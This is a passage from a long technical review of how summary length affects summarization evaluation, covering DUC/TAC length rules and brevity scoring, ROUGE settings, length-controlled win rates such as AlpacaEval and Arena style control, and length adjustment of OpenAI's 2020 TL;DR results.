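In DUC 2001, NIST gave the teams sets of about ten news articles, each set on one subject, and asked for summaries of each set in 50, 100, 200 and 400 words. In 2002 the targets were 10, 50, 100 and 200 words, plus 200 and 400 for summaries made only of sentences copied from the articles. Summaries of single articles had a target of 100 words in both years.

Retired information analysts wrote the longest reference summary first, then cut it down in steps to produce a reference for each shorter target length, such as 50 words. To score a system's summary, an analyst compared it with the reference of the same length, which had been divided into units of roughly a clause each. For each unit, the analyst marked the sentences in the system's summary that expressed any part of it, then judged how much of the unit's meaning those sentences conveyed, in steps from 0% to 100%.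 The average over all units is the summary's mean coverage. This measure is narrower than coverage as defined earlier, because it counts only the content that one person chose to put in one reference.

Over and Liggett (2002), in *Introduction to DUC-2002*, report that analysts judged 63,320 units in 6,742 summaries. The summaries conveyed nothing of 62% of the units. Even when a second person had written the summary being judged, the figure was about 42%, which Over and Liggett attribute to real differences in content. Two people given the same articles and the same number of words often pick different facts.

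Scores also tended to rise with the target length, even though longer references contain more to match. Scores are therefore comparable only between summaries with the same target length. For example, a coverage of 0.30 reflects a different level of performance at 200 words than at 50.

Summaries could exceed the target lengths. NIST's baselines copied the openings of articles and always ended with a complete sentence, so some ran up to 15 words over. Plain coverage can't fall when a summary gets longer, so a system scored on coverage alone should fill the target length, and slightly exceed it if no limit is enforced.

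### Paying for brevity

NIST added a second score in 2002 to counter this. Length-adjusted coverage combines coverage with a measure of how far the summary stays below its target:

$$\text{adjusted coverage} = \tfrac{2}{3}\,\text{coverage} + \tfrac{1}{3}\,\text{brevity}, \qquad \text{brevity} = \max\left(0,\; \frac{T - n}{T}\right)$$

Here *T* is the target length and *n* the actual length. An 80-word summary with a 100-word target has a brevity of 0.20, which adds 0.067 to its score. A summary at or over the target has a brevity of zero, but the formula doesn't penalize it further.

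Suppose analysts scored the two roommate summaries in this way, with the ten important facts as the reference:

| Target | 25 words, coverage 0.60 | 45 words, coverage 0.80 |
|---|---|---|
| 45 words | 0.55 | 0.53 |
| 50 words | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| 100 words | 0.65 | 0.72 |

The two summaries tie when the target is 50 words. The shorter one ranks higher if the target is lowered, and the longer one does if it is raised. The summaries are the same in every row, so the choice of target determines how much brevity counts. This is because twenty words are a much larger share of 45 than of 100.

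The formula's weights also favor short summaries. On a 100-word task, stopping ten words early raises the score as much as five more percentage points of coverage would. The best systems in DUC 2003 reached a coverage of just under 0.30 on one such task, or about three points for every ten words. Under the 2002 formula, such a system would raise its score by deleting ten average words, and would keep raising it by deleting more until the page was blank. A blank page has a brevity of 1 and scores 0.33, while a full-length summary with a coverage of 0.29 scores 0.19. Two of the human writers in 2003 had a coverage of 0.49, which would also have given them a score of only 0.33.

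In 2002, the two single-article summarizers that gained most from the adjustment for brevity came from the University of Montreal and the company BBN. BBN had entered a system that wrote headlines, though the task's target was 100 words. Under the formula, a ten-word headline earns 0.30 for brevity regardless of its content. Over and Liggett concluded that the adjustment worked, in that it rewarded shorter summaries over longer ones, but that the right amount of reward depends on the application.

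### Two systems that changed places

In 2003, NIST made the adjusted score an official measure for its three 100-word tasks. Radev, Otterbacher and colleagues (2003), in *MEAD ReDUCs*, print the results in full. The clearest reversal is between two of the 16 systems on Task 2, which asked for summaries of sets of articles about a single event:

| | System 12 | System 22 |
|---|---|---|
| Sentences per summary | 4.1 | 2.0 |
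| Sentences that matched part of the reference | 72% | 84% |
| Mean coverage | 0.24 | 0.22 |
| Place by coverage | 7th | 10th |
| Length-adjusted coverage | 0.14 | 0.18 |
| Place after adjustment | 11th | 4th |

System 12 covered slightly more of the reference content. System 22 wrote half as many sentences, and fewer of them were irrelevant. Because of this, the adjustment raised System 22 six places.

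The 2002 formula can't have produced these figures. Two-thirds of 0.24 is 0.16, and brevity can only add to that, yet system 12 scored 0.14. NIST must have made the measure harsher, and Radev and colleagues say that it now penalized summaries that weren't shorter than the target. So system 12 lost points for its length, and system 22 gained some.

The reversal is less dramatic than it looks, because the original order could have been due to chance. Dunlavy, Conroy and colleagues (2003), in *Performance of a Three-Stage System for Multi-Document Summarization*, found no significant differences in coverage at the 5% level among the top twelve entries for this task, which include both systems. The adjustment broke a near-tie in favour of the shorter summaries. Systems 13, 6 and 16 kept the first three places, and every human writer still ranked ahead of every system.

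On Task 4, where summaries had to answer a question, the top-ranked system depended on the measure. Dunlavy and colleagues' system had the highest coverage of the nine systems, with Radev and colleagues' system just behind. After the adjustment, Radev and colleagues' system ranked first and Dunlavy and colleagues' ranked fourth. Each team reported the measure on which it had done better. The differences in coverage among the top six entries were again small, well within what chance would produce.

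### Cutting summaries off

NIST dropped the bonus in 2004. *DUC 2004* set out new rules that assumed an application with a fixed amount of room for a summary, such as a box on a screen. Text that doesn't fit in the box is useless, so NIST cut off everything past the limit before scoring. A shorter summary earned nothing extra, because "the space is there to be used". The limits were 75 bytes for a very short summary and 665 bytes for a short one, where a byte is one letter, space or punctuation mark. NIST derived both from the summaries people had written the year before, when the targets were 10 and 100 words.

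A byte limit closes a small loophole in word limits, which let a system fit in more information by choosing long words or joining words with hyphens. It instead favors short words, which are easier to read. Later tasks nevertheless returned to word limits. NIST's *DUC 2005 Task, Documents for Summarization, and Measures* sets a limit of 250 words, defined as strings of characters between spaces, and TAC 2008 set a limit of 100. Both tasks still cut off the excess and gave no bonus for brevity.

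Under this rule, a system that writes 300 words gets a score for only the first 100, which removes the most obvious advantage of writing more. The rule resembles the one that Napoles and colleagues later proposed for comparing systems, except that here a system gets no credit for matching its rival in fewer words.

The rule also gives systems three strong incentives. The first is to fill the limit. If a system has said everything important in 60 words, another 40 words of marginal material can raise its coverage score but can't lower it. In one of the 2004 quality questions, NIST asked assessors how much "useless, confusing or repetitive text" they would remove if they were editing the summary. But the answer was a separate result that didn't change the coverage score, so a system could pad its summaries and still come first on coverage.

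The second incentive is to put the key facts first, in case the end gets cut off. News articles already do this, which made it hard for systems to stand out. One of NIST's baselines in 2004 took the first 665 bytes of the most recent article in the set. Over and Yen (2004), in *An Introduction to DUC-2004*, report that the systems' average coverage was indistinguishable from this baseline's, while human summaries covered more than twice as much as either.

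The third incentive is to squeeze more into the same space. Dunlavy and colleagues found in 2003 that their program tended to select long sentences, so that only two or three fitted into 100 words. They had it rank about 300 words' worth of sentences instead, and then deleted the parts that seemed least important:

- clauses built on an "-ing" verb, such as one saying that a ferry was sailing from Tallinn to Stockholm when it sank
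- clauses that begin with "who", "which", "when" or "where" and give background
- attributions, such as "the watchdog said Wednesday that"

The deletions made room for more sentences and seem to have helped, since the team's system ranked third, second and first among the systems on coverage in the three tasks it entered. They rarely broke a sentence, damaging only one of 91 on Task 2.

However, a check for broken sentences doesn't detect changes in meaning. In one of the team's examples, a federal safety watchdog says that a certain car appears to be involved in more fatal roll-over accidents than others of its kind. Removing the attribution turns the watchdog's accusation into the summary's own. The team knew that attributions can be informative but judged that other facts would be worth more. Coverage scores usually favor this choice, because they give credit for the extra sentence and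 deduct little or nothing for the missing source. A strict word limit can therefore remove caveats from a summary, as can a length penalty in training.

### Why a word limit doesn't fix the compression rate

With a 100-word limit, the compression rate depends on the length of the source. It is 25% for a 400-word article, 10% for a 1,000-word article, and 2.5% for a set of ten 400-word articles.

Summarizing a short source at 25% of its length is a different task from summarizing a long one at 2.5%. At 25%, a system can do well by trimming the less important clauses and keeping most of the rest. At 2.5%, it has to leave out nearly everything, and its score depends mainly on which few facts it picks. One system could easily beat another on short sources and lose to it on long ones. If a test set contains both, the average score depends on how many of each it has.

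A word limit is still fair to two systems that summarize the same text and both use all the space, because equal length then means equal compression. Problems arise when researchers average over sources of very different lengths, compare results from different datasets, or set a limit that doesn't suit the source. A post with 30 words' worth of important facts doesn't need a 100-word summary, but a system that fills the space will write one.

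Summary length can also be set as a percentage of the source, as SUMMAC did for some of its summaries and as the original plan for DUC intended. But a rate of 10% allows 20 words for the 200-word roommate post, which is too short to include the savings, and 500 words for a 5,000-word report, which is longer than many readers would want. In *Summarizing Text Documents* (1999), Goldstein, Kantrowitz and colleagues found that the length of human summaries of news articles had little to do with the length of the article, so compression rates fell as articles got longer. They took this as an argument for constant lengths over constant percentages. They also compared each system with randomly selected sentences at the same level of compression, much as Sun and colleagues did twenty years later.

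The better rule depends on what the summary is for. A notification or a search result has a fixed amount of space, which favours a limit in words. Someone deciding how much of a long report to read cares about the summary's length relative to the report. An ideal length would depend on how much of the source is worth including, which neither rule reflects.

### Is one length enough?

From 2003, NIST asked for only one length per task. Writing references and judging summaries at four lengths was expensive, and the organizers believed they lost little by stopping. *DUC in context* (Over, Dang and Harman, 2007) reports that scores generally dropped at shorter target lengths but that the systems' relative performance hardly depended on the target. In 2002, Over and Liggett had already noted a "surprising stability" in the rankings.

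Shapira, Gabay and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating Multiple System Summary Lengths*, reanalyzed the same data and reached a different conclusion. They ranked the DUC 2001 systems by the analysts' coverage scores at each length and measured how well the rankings agreed, on a scale where 1 means an identical order and 0 means no relationship. The rankings at 50 and 400 words had a correlation of 0.61. The system that came first at 50 words was sixth at both 200 and 400. The ranking at 100 words was closest to the others overall, but its correlation with the ranking at 400 words was only 0.73.

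Whether 0.61 is low depends on how much the rankings would change if the length stayed the same. In *The Effects of Human Variation in DUC Summarization Evaluation*, Harman and Over (2004) had one person score the same system summaries twice, each time against a reference by a different writer, for 20 of the 30 document sets in DUC 2001. The length was 50 words both times. The correlation between the two sets of system scores was 0.641.

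The references could differ a great deal. For a set of articles about crashes of US military aircraft, one writer described how common crashes are, which ones get press coverage and how the authorities investigate them. The other listed aircraft by type and year: four F-16s, two F-14s, three A-10s and so on. A system that picked out general statements would score well against the first reference and badly against the second, and its length would not explain the difference. On average, replacing one reference with the other changed the coverage score for a document set by nearly half.

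So going from 50 words to 400 changed the system rankings about as much as changing who wrote the 50-word references. Harman and Over called their correlation of 0.641 a sign of surprising stability, while Shapira and colleagues took their 0.61 to mean that rankings "can change quite significantly", so they disagree partly about how to describe a correlation of about 0.6.

The two correlations aren't strictly comparable, because Harman and Over used the systems' median scores while Shapira and colleagues used their ranks. Harman and Over also had fewer document sets, which adds noise and should lower their correlation. Still, the comparison suggests that much of the change in the systems' relative standing between 50 and 400 words could have come from the references rather than from differences in how well systems handle the two lengths.

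As further evidence, Shapira and colleagues report that the rankings generally agreed less as the lengths grew further apart, which pure noise wouldn't cause. But the analysts made each shorter reference by cutting down a longer one, so references of neighbouring lengths share more content than the shortest and longest do. This overlap would produce the same trend even if the systems were equally good at every length. The data can't separate the two explanations, and the question stayed open because, as of 2018, no other dataset had both several target lengths and human scores for each.

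Coverage scores are also noisier for shorter summaries, which matters for any test on posts like those in the TL;DR dataset. Over and Liggett's analysis of DUC 2002 estimated how much a single summary's coverage score varied for reasons other than the system and the document set. The standard deviation of this unexplained variation was about 0.08 at 200 words, 0.10 at 100, 0.12 at 50 and 0.20 at 10. A 50-word reference has only about four units, so covering one more or one fewer changes the score a lot. Any evaluation of very short summaries therefore needs many more of them to be as precise as an evaluation of longer ones.

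One target length was probably enough to show the differences DUC could detect. According to *DUC in context*, most automatic summaries didn't differ significantly from one another, and only those at the extremes usually did. A single length is enough to identify those extremes. It gives little information about the order of the systems in between, but with this much noise, four lengths wouldn't have given much more.

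A single target length also hides how a system's summaries improve when they have more room. To measure this without writing references for every length, Shapira and colleagues propose scoring summaries of all lengths against one set of 50-word references. This doesn't penalize long summaries, because extra words don't lower ROUGE recall. On the DUC 2001 data, ROUGE-1 recall had an average correlation of 0.86 with the analysts' scores when references and summaries had the same length, and 0.87 when all the references had 50 words. For ROUGE-2, which counts pairs of words, using only the 50-word references made the agreement slightly worse.

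Scoring summaries of all lengths against the same references makes it possible to plot each system's recall against summary length. The slope of the curve shows how much recall additional words add. One DUC system gained little after 200 words, and its 400-word summaries contained less of the reference than other systems' 200-word ones. Comparing systems only at equal lengths would not have revealed this. The method still can't determine how long a summary should be, because recall never falls as a summary grows.

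### A fixed length and a moving score

Even with the length fixed, a score depends on how researchers compute it. CLASSY, entered by a US government team, had the highest mean coverage on the main task of DUC 2004. It scored 0.30, against 0.26 for the next best system, but its lead over the next seven systems wasn't statistically significant.

CLASSY became a standard point of comparison for later research. Those comparisons mostly used ROUGE, which has many settings. Over and Yen report that in 2004 NIST set it to cut the summary and the references at 665 bytes, reduce words to their stems so that "crashed" matches "crash", and keep common words such as "the" and "of". Other researchers have cut at 100 words instead, or removed the common words, as Shapira and colleagues did. CLASSY's ROUGE-1 score on the same task ranges from 30.8 to 39.1 depending on such settings.

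That is a difference of 8.3 points for one system, more than random sentence selection gained in Sun and colleagues' test when its summaries nearly doubled in length. A researcher who compared CLASSY's lower score from one paper with a new system's score computed under more generous settings could report a large improvement where there was none.

Counting common words raises every system's score, because they appear in almost any English text and so match easily. Stemming creates extra matches. The cut-off determines how many words can match, so a byte limit and a word limit that look equivalent can favour different systems. For example, if a system uses short words, 665 bytes may hold 115 of them, and a 100-word limit would remove the last 15.

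The shared tasks avoided this problem because NIST scored every entry with the same program and settings. This, along with the length limit, helped make the results comparable. Under those conditions, word overlap agreed fairly well with human judgment. Across the systems on the main 2004 task, ROUGE-1 had a correlation of 0.84 with mean coverage, and the best variant reached 0.89.

### Several lengths again

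After 2002, most datasets, including CNN/DM and those for the remaining DUC and TAC tasks, had references of only one length. Some recent benchmarks again include references of several lengths. LCFO, which researchers at Meta published in 2024, contains documents of about 5,000 words, each with three human-written summaries at 20%, 10% and 5% of its length, or roughly 1,000, 500 and 250 words. Like SUMMAC, it uses percentages, but its documents are all long, so even the shortest summaries have room for a good deal of content.

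Judges rated summaries by humans and several language models at each length. The best model was GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model from that year. Its 5% summaries got ratings about 7% higher than the human ones, but it had no such lead at the longer lengths. If the benchmark had included only the 5% summaries, the model would have seemed to summarize better than people do.

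## How can a comparison be adjusted for length afterwards?

Researchers can estimate how strongly length affects the choices in a set of comparisons, usually with a regression, then calculate what the win rate would have been if both summaries had been the same length. Some well-known leaderboards for language models now rank systems this way. The adjusted win rate estimates how well a system uses a given number of words. It doesn't show how much of a win was due to bias toward longer summaries, because the adjustment also removes credit for useful facts in the extra words.

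### What does holding length fixed remove?

Preference training can raise a summarizer's win rate by improving the content at a given length or by making the summaries longer. Longer summaries may win because the extra words carry useful facts or because readers favour length itself.

Statisticians call length a mediator here, because training changes length, which then changes people's choices. The effect that training would have if length stayed the same is called its controlled direct effect. This effect excludes everything that happens through length, so it leaves out the value of the useful facts that longer summaries add, as well as the bias toward longer summaries.

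Suppose a policy copies the baseline's summary and adds a sentence with one important fact, such as the dwindling savings in the roommate post. Readers might prefer its summaries 70% of the time, but a perfect length adjustment would put the win rate at 50%. The adjusted rate is correct in that the policy is no better at using a given number of words, but someone who wants to advise the post's author would still be better off with the policy's summary.

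Length bias is a different quantity, the effect of length when the content stays the same. It can rarely be measured from past comparisons, because length and content nearly always change together. Measuring it requires new text, such as the padded answers in Soumik's test. The shortened answers alone couldn't have identified the bias, because a judge that favors length and a judge that favors completeness would both choose the full answer.

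### Regression on the length ratio

For its 2020 summarizers, OpenAI used a logistic regression, which predicts the probability of one of two outcomes. It predicts the labeler's choice from which policies wrote the two summaries and the ratio of their lengths:

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \sigma\left(\theta_A - \theta_B + \phi \log \frac{n_A}{n_B}\right)$$

Each policy has its own term θ, *n* is a summary's length, φ is the strength of the length effect, and σ is the logistic function. Because the formula uses the ratio of the two lengths, 45 tokens against 36 counts the same as 450 against 360.

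In an invented example, the policy's term is 0.4 higher than the baseline's, the length effect is 2, and the policy writes 45 tokens where the baseline writes 36. The logarithm of 45/36 is 0.223, which multiplied by 2 gives a length contribution of 0.446. Adding the 0.4 gives 0.846, which the logistic function turns into a win rate of 70%. At equal lengths, the logarithm of the ratio is 0, so only the 0.4 remains and the win rate is 60%.

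The two effects aren't known in advance, so the regression finds the values that best fit the labelers' choices. It needs comparisons with different length ratios because it estimates the effects from how the win rate changes with length. With the numbers above, the policy would win 75% of the comparisons in which its summary was 40% longer, but only 57% of those in which it was 5% shorter.

If the policy's summary were always 25% longer, there would be no such differences to work from. Every row of this table would fit the data equally well:

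| Length effect | Policy effect | Win rate, 45 tokens against 36 | Win rate at equal length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.85 | 70% | 70% |
| 1 | 0.62 | 70% | 65% |
| 2 | 0.40 | 70% | 60% |
| 3 | 0.18 | 70% | 54% |
| 4 | −0.05 | 70% | 49% |

Real data are rarely that extreme, but the less the two systems' lengths overlap, the more the result depends on the formula rather than the comparisons. OpenAI kept only reference summaries of 24 to 48 tokens, partly because shorter ones would have overlapped little in length with its policies' summaries. Adjusting for length with this regression reduced the policies' lead over the references but didn't eliminate it.

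The regression also assumes that nothing else affects both length and preference. Both summaries describe the same post, so a complicated post doesn't automatically favour either one. But a policy that is better at identifying the important points in a post may produce a longer summary because it has more points to include. The regression would then attribute to length some of the preference that was due to identifying those points.

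### Length-controlled AlpacaEval

The best-known version of this adjustment comes from Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*. AlpacaEval is a benchmark of 805 general instructions. A GPT-4 judge compares each model's answers with those of a baseline model, also a version of GPT-4. The regression predicts the judge's preference for model *m* over baseline *b* on instruction *x*:

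$$\sigma\left(\theta_m - \theta_b + \phi_{m,b} \tanh\left(\frac{n_m - n_b}{s}\right) + (\psi_m - \psi_b)\,\gamma_x\right)$$

The length term divides the difference in length by its standard deviation, *s*, and then applies tanh. Because tanh levels off, a difference of one standard deviation counts as 0.76, two as 0.96, and larger differences as only slightly more. The last term accounts for the difficulty of the instruction, γ, which can affect the two models differently. To get the length-controlled win rate, Dubois and colleagues set the length term to zero and average the predictions over all instructions. A model compared with itself still scores 50%, and swapping the two models turns a 60% win rate into 40%.

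The first check was whether a model could raise its score just by writing more. The baseline model's unadjusted win rate against its own ordinary answers ranged from 22.9% to 64.3%, depending on whether it was asked for concise or detailed answers. After the adjustment, the range was 41.9% to 51.6%.

They also compared the rankings with those of Chatbot Arena, a website where people choose between answers by two anonymous models. Across 38 models, adjusting for length raised the correlation from 0.94 to 0.98, though with so few models the increase could still be chance (p = 0.07). The better agreement suggests that the adjusted judge ranks models more as people do. But Arena voters may also favour longer answers, so the agreement does not show that either ranking is free of length bias.

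Similar adjustments are now routine. According to *RSI Arena* (2026), the leaderboard at Arena.ai, formerly Chatbot Arena, has controlled for style by default since May 2025, adjusting for length and the numbers of headings, list items and bold passages. *RSI Arena* copies the method and measures length as the difference between two answers' lengths divided by their sum. For answers of 45 and 36 tokens this is 0.11, half the log ratio, so the two measures behave almost identically for summaries of such similar lengths. *Quality Determines Direction, Length Shapes Magnitude* (2026) uses a similar length term from another benchmark, Arena-Hard-v2.

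A length-controlled win rate is an average over a system's answers. As *One Bias After Another* notes, it estimates a preference between systems, so it can't show in which individual comparisons length determined the winner.

### Can the adjustment remove real quality?

Hu and colleagues argue that the length-controlled win rate is unreliable because it disagrees with people. They compared it with the human choices from their test of GPT-4's concise and detailed answers:

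| GPT-4's answers | Length-controlled win rate | People, against ordinary answers | People, against answers of similar length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concise | 35.2% | 10.8% | 29.6% |
| Detailed | 54.1% | 61.6% | 56.0% |
| Detailed, relevant and logical | 49.4% | 66.7% | 58.9% |

A length-controlled win rate is supposed to estimate preferences at equal length, so the last column is a fairer test than the middle column, which the criticism is based on. The gaps in the last column are about 6, 2 and 10 points, while those in the middle column reach 24.

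The 10-point gap is still a problem. After the adjustment, the detailed, relevant and logical answers have no advantage, but people preferred them to answers of similar length 59% of the time. The regression may have attributed preferences to length that were due to content. The comparison answers may also have been weaker than usual, because GPT-4 had to write them to a prescribed length.

The two teams also disagree about what an adjustment should do. Dubois and colleagues count it as a success if asking a model for more detail barely changes its score, because they want to rate the model, not the prompt. But if the extra detail makes an answer more useful, an unchanged score doesn't reflect the improvement.

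Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026), in *What Wins a Vote?*, tested whether adjusted rankings measure ability better, using about 137,000 votes from Compar:IA, a French government website that works like Chatbot Arena. Adjusting for formatting, length and features of the language moved 36 of 116 models by at least ten places. The site's public leaderboard has its own control for length and formatting, and switching it on in July 2026 moved GPT-5.3 from 47th place to first.

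The adjusted rankings didn't agree better with tests of ability than the unadjusted ones did. For the 38 models that also had a score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, the correlation with that score fell from 0.72 to 0.64 after the full adjustment. The drop could be due to chance, so it doesn't show that the adjustment made the rankings worse. But the result doesn't support the idea that an adjusted ranking is the true one.

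This doesn't contradict the AlpacaEval result. Dubois and colleagues adjusted a model's judgments and checked them against human votes, while Zilinskas and colleagues adjusted human votes and checked them against benchmarks. Adjusting for length could make a model's judgments agree better with human votes without making human votes agree better with benchmarks.

Zilinskas and colleagues also found the effect of length hard to separate from the effects of other features. Longer answers tended to have more bold text and more lists, so the estimate for each feature depended on which others were in the regression. Summaries of Reddit posts have little formatting, but longer ones may contain more names, more sentences or more copied text, and a regression with only a length term would attribute their effects to length. The researchers recommend publishing raw and adjusted rankings together and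 explaining what the adjustment removes.

### One length effect for every system

OpenAI's regression has a single length effect, so it assumes that a given increase in length helps every system equally. That assumption is doubtful. When OpenAI estimated the effect separately for each system on CNN/DM, an extra 100 characters was associated with a score 0.14 points higher on a seven-point scale for the human references, but 1.28 points higher for one preference-trained policy. The references were nearly twice as long as that policy's summaries, which may explain much of the difference.

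On Compar:IA, an extra standard deviation of length was associated with 45% higher odds of winning among answers below the median length, but only 6% higher odds among longer answers. A single estimate for both groups would be too low for the short answers and too high for the long ones.

Dubois and colleagues estimate a separate length effect for each model they compare with the baseline. This is more flexible, but each estimate uses fewer comparisons.

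If two systems benefit differently from extra words, their win rate at equal length depends on what that length is. Suppose the length effect is 3 for a policy and 2 for the baseline, and the two are equally good at 25 tokens. At 45 tokens each, the policy would win 64% of the time. Which win rate matters depends on how long the summary should be, and the regression can't determine that.

### Comparing only summaries of similar length

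A simpler method is to ignore all comparisons where the summaries differ in length by more than a few tokens. This needs no formula for the effect of length, but it can discard most of the data.

Suppose the policy's summaries average 45 tokens with a standard deviation of 4, the baseline's average 36 with a standard deviation of 6, and the two lengths vary independently. The two summaries would be within two tokens of each other in only about 10% of pairs. Keeping only those pairs would reduce 1,000 comparisons to about 100 and increase the margin of error from about three percentage points to about ten.

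The remaining summaries would also be unusual. In this example, summaries of equal length average about 42 tokens, which is short for the policy and very long for the baseline. The comparison favours the policy if the baseline's summaries of this length are mainly rambling, but favours the baseline if they are longer because they contain more information. Either way, the result may not apply to the summaries that the two systems usually write.

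Another version keeps all the comparisons, splits them by whether the system's summary was longer or shorter, and averages the two groups' win rates. If a system's summary is longer 90% of the time and wins 73% of those comparisons, but wins only 45% of the rest, its raw win rate is 70% and its balanced win rate is 59%. The smaller group counts for half of the result, so a few odd summaries in it can change the result a lot.

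Dubois and colleagues showed how someone could exploit this. They cut GPT-4's answers to a few characters, except for those that were much better than the baseline's and about as long. The plain win rate was suitably low, at 3.7%, because most of the answers were useless. Balancing raised it by 40.8 points. The regression is vulnerable too, because it can attribute the useless answers' losses to their length. Without a safeguard, it gave a win rate of 25.9%. A mild penalty on large length effects cut this to 12.2%, which is still far too high.

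Hu and colleagues' length bands avoid the shortage of matching pairs, but they hide cases where a system writes too much. In one of their examples, the task is to decide whether a tweet is offensive, and the tested answer is hundreds of words long. People preferred a much shorter answer, while the GPT-4 judge preferred the long one. When the comparison answer was just as long, people and the judge agreed, but only because the short answer people had preferred was no longer an option.

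Researchers can also plot quality against length, with a separate line for each system. The gap between the lines shows whether one system is better at every length or only at some. Where one line is missing, the systems' lengths don't overlap. As with matching, each point may rest on few summaries. Different points can also represent different posts. If a system writes 28 tokens about simple posts and 45 about complicated ones, its line may slope downwards only because complicated posts are harder to summarize.

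### Dividing and cutting

Dividing a score by length assumes that a good summary's score should rise in proportion to its length, which favors very short summaries. "My roommate owes rent" conveys one of the ten important facts in four words, or 0.25 facts per word, so it scores higher than both earlier roommate summaries. Sun and colleagues' comparison with random sentences reduces this problem.

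Dubois and colleagues tried several ways of dividing win rates by length. The best used a curve that flattens out for large differences in length. It did almost as well as their regression, with a correlation of 0.96 with Chatbot Arena, and was harder to exploit by cutting answers short. But the result is no longer a win rate, so a score of 60% for one system doesn't imply 40% for the other.

Cutting the longer summary to the length of the shorter one makes the lengths equal, but the writer of the longer summary didn't plan for the cut. Cut to 25 words, the longer roommate summary ends after the threat of eviction. It keeps the detail that the roommate is an old friend but loses the savings, the payments so far and the request for advice. It now has five of the ten facts, against six in the summary written to be short. A writer who had known about the limit would probably have dropped the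 friendship and kept the request for advice. Cutting is fair when everyone knows the limit in advance, as in the DUC tasks from 2004. A limit imposed afterwards penalizes any system that puts something important at the end.

### Asking both systems for the same length

Researchers can avoid adjusting for length afterwards by giving both systems the same target length before they generate summaries. Each system can then select content to fit that length, and no one has to estimate how much length affects the comparison.

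*Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024) did something similar with 802 of AlpacaEval's instructions. Three strong models answered each one, and the shortest answer set the word limit and served as the baseline for comparison. Any answer over the limit lost automatically.

Many models of the time couldn't keep to the limit, and this affected the results:

| | Over the limit | Win rate | Win rate when within the limit |
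|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo (April 2024) | 49.3% | 29.2% | 58% |
| Llama 3 70B | 10.2% | 38.5% | 43% |

The last column follows from the other two, since every win came from an answer within the limit. Llama won more often overall, but GPT-4 Turbo did better when it kept to the limit. Each model kept to the limit on a different set of instructions, so the last column isn't a fair ranking either. The results do show that a strict limit can measure compliance as much as quality, which is also a concern with Li and colleagues' 48-word rule on TL;DR. A year later, *LIFEBench* (2025) still found models generally unreliable at following length instructions, particularly for long texts.

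Setting a maximum length also doesn't make lengths equal, because one system can stop well short of it. Even if every system wrote exactly the requested length, the comparison would measure something slightly different from a regression. It would show how well each system performs when asked for, say, 36 tokens, and a policy that usually writes 45 may not be at its best at that length.

Setting the length of a model's answers directly can reveal effects that adjusting for length afterwards would hide. Han (2026), in *Off-Target Effects of Response-Style Alignment in a Korean 27B Language Model*, trained a model to write short, plain answers. The median answer fell from at least 1,329 characters to 152. The model also became about 22 percentage points less likely to include standard warnings in investment guidance, such as the warning that customers can lose their money.

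Han then compared the original and retrained models at set lengths. At 400 characters or more, the gap was only three to five points, and at 200 or fewer there was no clear gap. Most of the loss therefore came from shorter answers. Adjusting for length would have made the two models look nearly equal, even though customers were getting fewer warnings. Han couldn't confirm afterwards which model had produced which of these answers, so the figures are provisional.

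### Rewriting the text

Rewriting a text to change only its length comes closest to measuring length bias itself, but a rewrite usually changes other things too. For example, when Yang and colleagues had a model lengthen the weaker legal texts, the model may also have added useful analysis.

Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024), in *RATE*, propose rewriting each text twice. To test how a reward model responds to length, they use a language model to shorten a long answer and then lengthen the shortened version. They compare the rewards of the two rewrites and leave out the original. Other changes the language model tends to make, such as correcting typos, should affect both rewrites and cancel out.

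They tested this on film reviews by checking whether starting with a vowel, which shouldn't matter, changed the reward. They added typos only to the reviews that started with a vowel. One such review had a reward of −7.6. When a model rewrote it to start with a consonant, the reward rose to −5.6, which would suggest that the vowel had lowered it by two points. But the model had also corrected the typos. When it rewrote the review again to start with a vowel, the reward stayed at −5.6, so the vowel had made no difference.

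On real reward models, the method gave much smaller estimates of the effect of length than a simple comparison of long and short answers did. Reber and colleagues suggest that much of the apparent length bias in reward models may arise because the longer answers in such comparisons also differ in other ways.

The method assumes that the accidental changes don't depend on the direction of the rewrite, and that they change the reward by the same amount whether the text is long or short.

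The assumption about direction is hard to defend for summaries. A model that shortens a 45-token summary will often drop a fact. If it then lengthens the summary from the short version alone, it can't restore that fact and has to pad or invent something. The two rewrites then differ in content as well as length, and the errors don't cancel. Researchers could count the facts in both and keep only the pairs with equal counts. The remaining difference would mostly reflect padding, so it would measure length bias much more closely, but it couldn't show how much readers value the extra facts in longer summaries.

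## How much of OpenAI's 2020 result survives a length adjustment?

Most of the 2020 result survives a length adjustment. Labelers preferred the 6.7B policy's summaries to the human-written references 70% of the time, or about 65% after the adjustment. The policy also kept about two-thirds of its lead over its supervised baseline. The two-thirds figure is uncertain because the adjustment assumes that extra length helps every system equally. On news articles, extra length helped some systems more than others, and whether the policy beat the references there depends on which summaries the adjustment lengthens or shortens.

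### A task with a ceiling

Stiennon and colleagues defined the task as writing the best possible summary in fewer than 48 tokens. They judged a summary by how faithfully it conveyed the post to someone who would read only the summary. Like the DUC rules from 2004 onwards, this definition sets a maximum length but gives no credit for writing less. Their instructions gave concision little weight, and they told labelers there were no "hard and fast rules" for trading one quality against another.

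Because the team had discarded references under 24 tokens, a policy's summary could never be twice as long as the reference it was compared with. This filter also made the references harder to beat. On average, the reward model scored the discarded references more than half a point lower than the ones the team kept, which makes their odds of winning a comparison about 1.6 times lower. If the team had included the discarded references, the policies would probably have won more often.

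The policies' summaries still grew toward the longest length allowed. Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2024) rebuilt the project in *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* and found that OpenAI's original policy always finished its summaries within 48 tokens. They suspect that training gave a fixed score of −1 to any summary unfinished at the limit, on a scale where the average reference summary scores 0. Under such a rule, a policy can gain by writing up to the limit but loses by running past it.

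### Five points or a third?

In the main test, labelers compared each model's summary of a post with the reference summary. They preferred the 1.3B policy's summary to the reference 61% of the time, and the 6.7B policy's 70% of the time. For a supervised model ten times the size of the 1.3B policy, the figure was 43%.

Stiennon and colleagues used the regression from the previous section to estimate these preferences at equal length. The 6.7B policy's win rate fell by about five points, to 65%. OpenAI concluded that length explains a minority of the gains, but also reported that it explains about a third of the gap between the 6.7B policy and the 6.7B supervised baseline, which sounds like a larger effect.

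The two figures differ because the five points are the change in the policy's win rate against the references, while the one-third is a share of the gap between the policy and the baseline. The adjustment affects both systems, lowering the policy's win rate because its summaries are longer than the references and raising the baseline's if its summaries are shorter.

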